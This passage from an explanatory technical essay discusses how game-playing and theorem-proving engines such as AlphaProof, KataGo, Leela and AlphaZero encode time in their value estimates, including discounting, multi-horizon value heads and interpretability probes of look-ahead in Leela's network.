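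AlphaProof combines a step cost with a discount. It writes mathematical proofs in Lean, a formal language that lets a computer check every step (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025, *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*). Each action is a tactic, a short command that advances the proof, and carries a penalty of 1 point.

If a proof splits into several parts, AlphaProof counts only the longest branch. A proof with two branches of 10 tactics each therefore has a better value than one with branches of 11 and 1, even though it has 20 tactics in total and the other has 12. The researchers chose this rule because it encourages the program to divide a problem into parts of similar difficulty.

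The value V is thus minus the number of tactics remaining in the longest branch. The search converts it with the formula

Q = γ^(−V − 1)

If one tactic remains, V is −1 and Q is 1. With γ = 0.99, for example, Q is 0.961 when five tactics remain and 0.611 when fifty remain. The conversion maps any number of remaining tactics to a value between 0 and 1, which the PUCT rule can combine with the priors.

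AlphaProof averages the number of steps before applying the discount, whereas MuZero averages values that are already discounted. Suppose one tactic leads to a proof in either 5 or 55 more steps, with equal probability, and another always leads to a proof in 30. AlphaProof gives both tactics the same Q, 0.747. If it averaged discounted values instead, the uncertain tactic would have a Q of 0.771. Averaging discounted values therefore favours a chance of finishing very quickly, even when the average number of steps is the same.

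A step cost is less suitable for a two-player game. If both players received a small penalty c for every ply, the loser's return after T plies would be −1 − cT, so a losing player could improve its return by losing sooner. The two players' rewards would also no longer sum to zero, so the engine couldn't get one player's value by reversing the sign of the other's.

Developers can avoid both problems by giving the winner 1 − cT and the loser −(1 − cT), with T counted from the start of the game. The step cost c must be small enough that the longest possible win is still worth more than a draw. The hand-tuned reward for the opposition game has this form, with c = 1/180, so a win is worth nothing only if the game reaches its limit.

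## What a value estimate does and does not say about time

A user has to know which reward the developers trained the engine on to interpret a value of 0.74, because the same number can describe a position whose outcome is uncertain in one engine and a certain but distant win in another.

### One number under each design

An undiscounted value of 0.9 describes only the expected result. White may win 90% of the time and otherwise draw, or win 95% of the time and otherwise lose, and in both cases the games may last 10 plies or 200. A long win can have a lower value because it gives the engine more chances to make a mistake, but the value alone doesn't show whether it is below 1 because the win is long or because it is difficult.

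An undiscounted value doesn't show progress toward a win. It can stay at 0.99 for forty moves whether the engine is carrying out a mating plan or moving a rook back and forth.

A discounted value combines the result with the delay. At γ = 0.997, these three positions have the same value:

| Chance of winning (otherwise a draw) | Plies until the win | Discounted value |
|---|---|---|
| 74% | 0 | 0.74 |
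| 86% | 50 | 0.74 |
| 100% | 100 | 0.74 |

Discounting can only shrink the reward for a win, so the chance of winning must be at least 74%. A user who reads the value as the chance of winning will underestimate that chance whenever the win takes time.

KataGo's total utility is harder to interpret because it includes a score utility. With a score weight of 0.4, the score utility can add or subtract up to 0.4, so a total of 0.9 could correspond to a win/loss value anywhere from 0.5 to 1, which is a winning chance of 75% to 100%.

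The total doesn't give the margin either, because KataGo recentres the score curve at the start of each search. A certain win by 2 points when KataGo had predicted a win by 10 has the same total, 0.90, as a certain win by 52 when it had predicted a win by 60. Users can instead read KataGo's separate predictions of the winner and the score.

Leela's moves-left bonus isn't added to its value estimate, so a value of 0.9 is still the expected result of the game, even when it's displayed beside an estimate of 40 remaining plies. The 40 plies are an average over wins, draws and losses.

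### Recovering the delay from two discounts

One discounted value can't separate the chance of winning from the delay, but two can if the length of the win is fixed. Suppose a network has two value heads, trained with the discounts γ₁ and γ₂, and a position leads to a win after T plies with probability p and otherwise to a draw. The two values are

v₁ = p·γ₁^T and v₂ = p·γ₂^T

Dividing one by the other removes p, which leaves

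T = ln(v₁/v₂) / ln(γ₁/γ₂)

With p = 0.9 and T = 50, the values are 0.774 at γ = 0.997 and 0.545 at γ = 0.99. Their ratio is 1.42, which gives T = 50. Dividing 0.774 by 0.997⁵⁰ then gives p = 0.9.

One of the heads can be an ordinary undiscounted one, which gives p directly. An AlphaZero-style engine already has such a head, so it would need only one more to estimate T.

The choice of discounts determines how much an error in the values matters. The last column shows how far the estimate of T moves if the value at the lower discount is 0.01 too low:

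| Discounts | Values for p = 0.9, T = 50 | Error in T |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0.99 | 0.900 and 0.545 | 1.8 plies |
| 0.997 and 0.99 | 0.774 and 0.545 | 2.6 plies |
| 1 and 0.997 | 0.900 and 0.774 | 4.3 plies |
| 0.999 and 0.997 | 0.856 and 0.774 | 6.5 plies |

Discounts that are close together give similar values, so a small error has a large effect. A very low discount makes the value itself too small to estimate reliably. At γ = 0.9, the value of the same position is only 0.005, and an error of 0.01 would hide it completely.

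The formula also assumes that every game that isn't a win is a draw. If White wins 90% of games and loses 10%, all after 50 plies, the formula still gives T = 50, but it gives p = 0.8, which is the win probability minus the loss probability. If wins and losses take different times, two values aren't enough to find the four unknowns (the two probabilities and the two times). A network could avoid this problem by predicting wins and losses separately, as the ranking program for the opposition game does.

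### When the length varies

Suppose White again wins 90% of the time, but half of the wins take 10 plies and the other half take 90. The average is still 50 plies. The values are 0.780 at γ = 0.997 and 0.589 at γ = 0.99. From these, the formula estimates an 88% chance of winning and an average of 40 plies to a win, both of which are too low.

The error arises because an average of discounted results gives quick wins more weight. The lower the discount, the more they dominate.

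A third discount can reveal the problem. If the win had an 88% chance and took 40 plies, its value at γ = 0.95 would be 0.11. The actual value is 0.27, so a single fixed length can't explain all three values.

Combining an undiscounted head with a discounted value gives a better estimate of the average length when the discount is close to 1. In this example, γ = 0.99 gives 42 plies, γ = 0.997 gives 48, and γ = 0.9999 gives almost exactly 50. But at γ = 0.9999, an error of 0.01 in the discounted value moves the estimate by more than 100 plies, so the estimate is useless unless the network is extremely accurate.

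In principle, exact values at enough different discounts determine the whole distribution of game lengths. *Estimating scale-invariant future in continuous time* (2018) recovers the timing of rewards with an inverse Laplace transform, which turns values at many discount rates into a function of time. The estimates become less precise for rewards further in the future. A game engine using this method would therefore distinguish a win in 5 plies from one in 15 more easily than a win in 85 from one in 95.

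A network can also learn the distribution of discounted results instead of their average. In the example with wins after 10 or 90 plies, the discounted result at γ = 0.997 is 0.970 for a quick win, 0.763 for a slow one and 0 for a draw. If the network predicts these results with probabilities of 45%, 45% and 10%, a single discount is enough to recover the probability of each win length, because each winning result corresponds to one length. An ordinary value head would output only the average result, 0.780.

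### Networks that learn several discounts

Some reinforcement learning systems already learn values at several discounts, though for other purposes. In *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (2019), Fedus, Gelada and colleagues gave a network one shared body and a small output layer for each discount. They wanted to imitate hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward t steps away is worth 1/(1 + kt) of its full value. Psychologists have found this pattern in humans and animals.

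The method works because a hyperbolic curve is a weighted average of exponential ones. For k = 1, for example, the average of γ^t over all γ between 0 and 1 is 1/(1 + t). The network learns values at a limited set of discounts, and a weighted sum of them approximates the hyperbolic value.

A constant risk at each step acts like an exponential discount, but Fedus and colleagues note that an uncertain risk can produce a hyperbolic one. This matters when estimating the time to a win from an undiscounted value, which self-play mistakes lower more for longer wins. Suppose the risk of spoiling a win averages 1% per ply but varies between positions that the network can't tell apart. If the risks follow the exponential distribution used in the paper, the chance of completing a win that takes 200 plies is 0.333. A user who assumed a constant 1% risk would interpret 0.333 as a win in about 110 plies.

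The hyperbolic method was tested in Pathworld, a simple environment where the agent chooses one path and follows it to the end. Path i is i² steps long and has a reward of i, so larger rewards lie on longer, riskier paths. The risk per step changes from one episode to the next. The hyperbolic estimates had a mean squared error of 0.002, compared with at least 0.566 for any single discount tested. A discount of 0.975 led the agent to choose the right path but still gave poor estimates of what the paths were worth, so good choices alone don't show that the values are accurate.

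On Atari, the hyperbolic agent beat Rainbow, a strong existing program, in 14 of 19 games. An agent that learned the same set of values but acted on only one of them did about equally well, so Fedus and colleagues conclude that the benefit came from learning several values at once, which seems to improve the shared part of the network. They did not use the values to estimate when a reward would arrive, which would be harder in Atari, with its many rewards, than in a board game with a single result.

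*Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) extends the approach by learning a distribution of returns for each discount. According to the paper, a finite set of discounts only approximates other discount curves, but predicting over several time horizons helps the network learn richer representations.

Neuroscientists have studied similar ideas. *Temporal-Difference Reinforcement Learning with Distributed Representations* (Kurth-Nelson and Redish, 2009) models an animal as a group of small agents with different discounts, whose combined behaviour shows hyperbolic discounting. *A multidimensional distributional map of future reward in dopamine neurons* (2025) points out that an average discounted value discards information about the size and timing of rewards, and proposes learning the joint distribution of size and timing.

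### Look-ahead inside Leela's network

A network may contain information about time that its value output leaves out. The network's shared body computes thousands of intermediate numbers, called activations, which could distinguish a mate in 3 from a mate in 30 even if the value is 1 for both.

An undiscounted engine has some use for information about how far away a win is. When the fifty-move count is high, a mate in 5 may still win while a mate in 15 comes too late, so an accurate value depends on the distance. The policy head may also need to represent future moves to find the right first move.

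*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues) found that Leela's network does represent future moves. The experiments used about 22,500 puzzles that the network solves without search but a smaller Leela network fails to solve. In one of them, White sacrifices a knight, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White mates with a rook.

The network has a separate set of activations for each square of the board. The researchers replaced the activations on one square with those from a slightly altered position and measured the effect on the log odds of the correct first move. Doing this in layer 10 on the square where White's second move lands, which is the rook's destination in the example, reduced the log odds by an average of 1.88, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Apart from this square, the first move's destination and the altered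 square, the most influential square in each puzzle had an average effect of only 0.55.

They also identified a part of the network that carries information from the second move's destination to the first's. They trained a probe to predict White's second move from the activations, and it was correct in 92% of the puzzles.

These experiments test whether the network represents a particular future move, not whether it represents the distance to mate. A network could represent the rook move without representing that it ends the game, or that a different line would take ten moves longer.

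Sandmann and colleagues repeated the tests on puzzles where an intermediate layer ranked the correct move first but the final output did not. The network still represented the future moves of the correct line, and the probe's accuracy reached 79%, compared with 90% on solved puzzles. In 97.0% of the unsolved puzzles, the value head also scored the position after the correct move higher than the position after the policy head's top move.

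The researchers then changed the activations in layer 13 to make the network put less weight on the opponent's threats. This recovered 71.7% of the solutions in the main set of such puzzles. The network could therefore have computed much of the right answer even when it played the wrong move.

About half of the checkmate puzzles were mates in two, but the main experiments didn't test whether the activations distinguish these from longer mates. The results also don't show what the network represents when many moves win and differ only in how quickly they do so.

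### A test for distance to mate

Researchers could use an endgame tablebase to test directly whether a network's activations encode the distance to mate. They could start with won positions from one ending, such as rook against bare king, and keep only those with a value estimate above 0.99. They could then train a probe on each layer's activations to predict the distance to mate, and test it on new positions. Mirror images of a position would have to be kept together in either the training set or the test set, so that the probe couldn't succeed through memorization.

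Distance to mate is related to simple features of the board, so a successful prediction wouldn't be enough. For example, a rook can mate a bare king only at the edge, so mate is usually further away when the king is in the centre. The probe should do better than a model given only the piece positions and the distances between them. It should also do better than the same probe on a network with random parameters, a comparison that both studies of look-ahead included.

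A moves-left head directly trains the shared body to predict game length, so a network with this head might pass the test for that reason alone. To find out whether an undiscounted value and a policy are enough, researchers would need to test a network trained without a moves-left head. They should also compare distance to mate with the actual length of the engine's games, since an engine that delays its wins may have learned the length of its games instead.

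Even a successful probe would show only that the information is present in the network's activations. To test whether the network uses it, researchers could shift the activations in the direction the probe associates with a shorter mate and see whether the preferred move changes. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) used a similar intervention on AlphaZero in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*. Strengthening the activations for a strategic concept could improve AlphaZero's moves in puzzles about that concept.

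Another test uses the fifty-move count and needs only the value output. Suppose White has a mate in 12 with king and rook, which takes 23 plies. White can still mate in time if the count stands at 77 plies, but not at 78. Researchers could keep the pieces fixed, raise the count and record where the value falls. If it falls at a higher count for shorter mates, the network has information about distance that the value doesn't show when the count is low. If it doesn't fall, the reason may be that such high counts were rare in training.

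### Equal values and slow wins

When an engine values two moves equally, its choice between them is easy to mistake for ignorance. In an example from Schut and colleagues, AlphaZero, playing Black in a drawn queen ending, pushes a pawn to g4 and forces the draw. A grandmaster in their study called this "Practically definitely a wrong move" and would have preferred a queen move such as Qd2, which carries no risk and gives White a chance to go wrong.

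If both moves draw with best play, 0 is the correct value for each. AlphaZero may have calculated the consequences correctly, but these values don't favor the draw that is harder for the opponent to reach. Schut and colleagues also point out that AlphaZero chooses moves as if its opponent were equally strong, whereas a human player hopes for mistakes.

AlphaZero chose the quicker way to end the game here. An engine that is indifferent to time doesn't favor long games either, so it can pick the faster or the slower of two equally valued moves.

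Two moves can still get equal values by mistake, if the network fails to distinguish a winning move from a drawing one. In positions with few pieces, a tablebase can show whether this has happened. If both moves have the same result in the tablebase, the equal values are correct, even if one move is faster or easier than the other.

A slow win can also have several explanations. Schut and colleagues write that AlphaZero sometimes chooses slow strategic wins because its training doesn't reward speed. Their example is a position in which a grandmaster wanted to sacrifice a bishop on h7, but AlphaZero made a quiet pawn move to f3. According to the paper's own analysis, the sacrifice leads only to a draw, so AlphaZero had a good reason to choose the slower move, and the example doesn't show indifference between a quick win and a slow one.

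When an engine plays a slower win although a quick one exists, it may have missed the quick win or found it and treated the two as equal. The search tree can help distinguish these cases. If the search has proved that the quick move mates, the engine didn't miss it. A high value without a proof shows only that the engine rates the move as winning.

Another way is to penalize delay, as in the Hex tests where waiting lost the game. In a rook ending with a mate in 5, which takes nine plies, researchers could set the fifty-move count to 91, so that White has to mate by the shortest route. If the engine delays at a count of zero but mates in time at 91, it can find the mate, but it may not have found it in the original search. At 91, the approaching draw lowers the values of the slower moves and directs more visits to the fast one. If the engine also fails at 91, indifference can't be the whole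 explanation.
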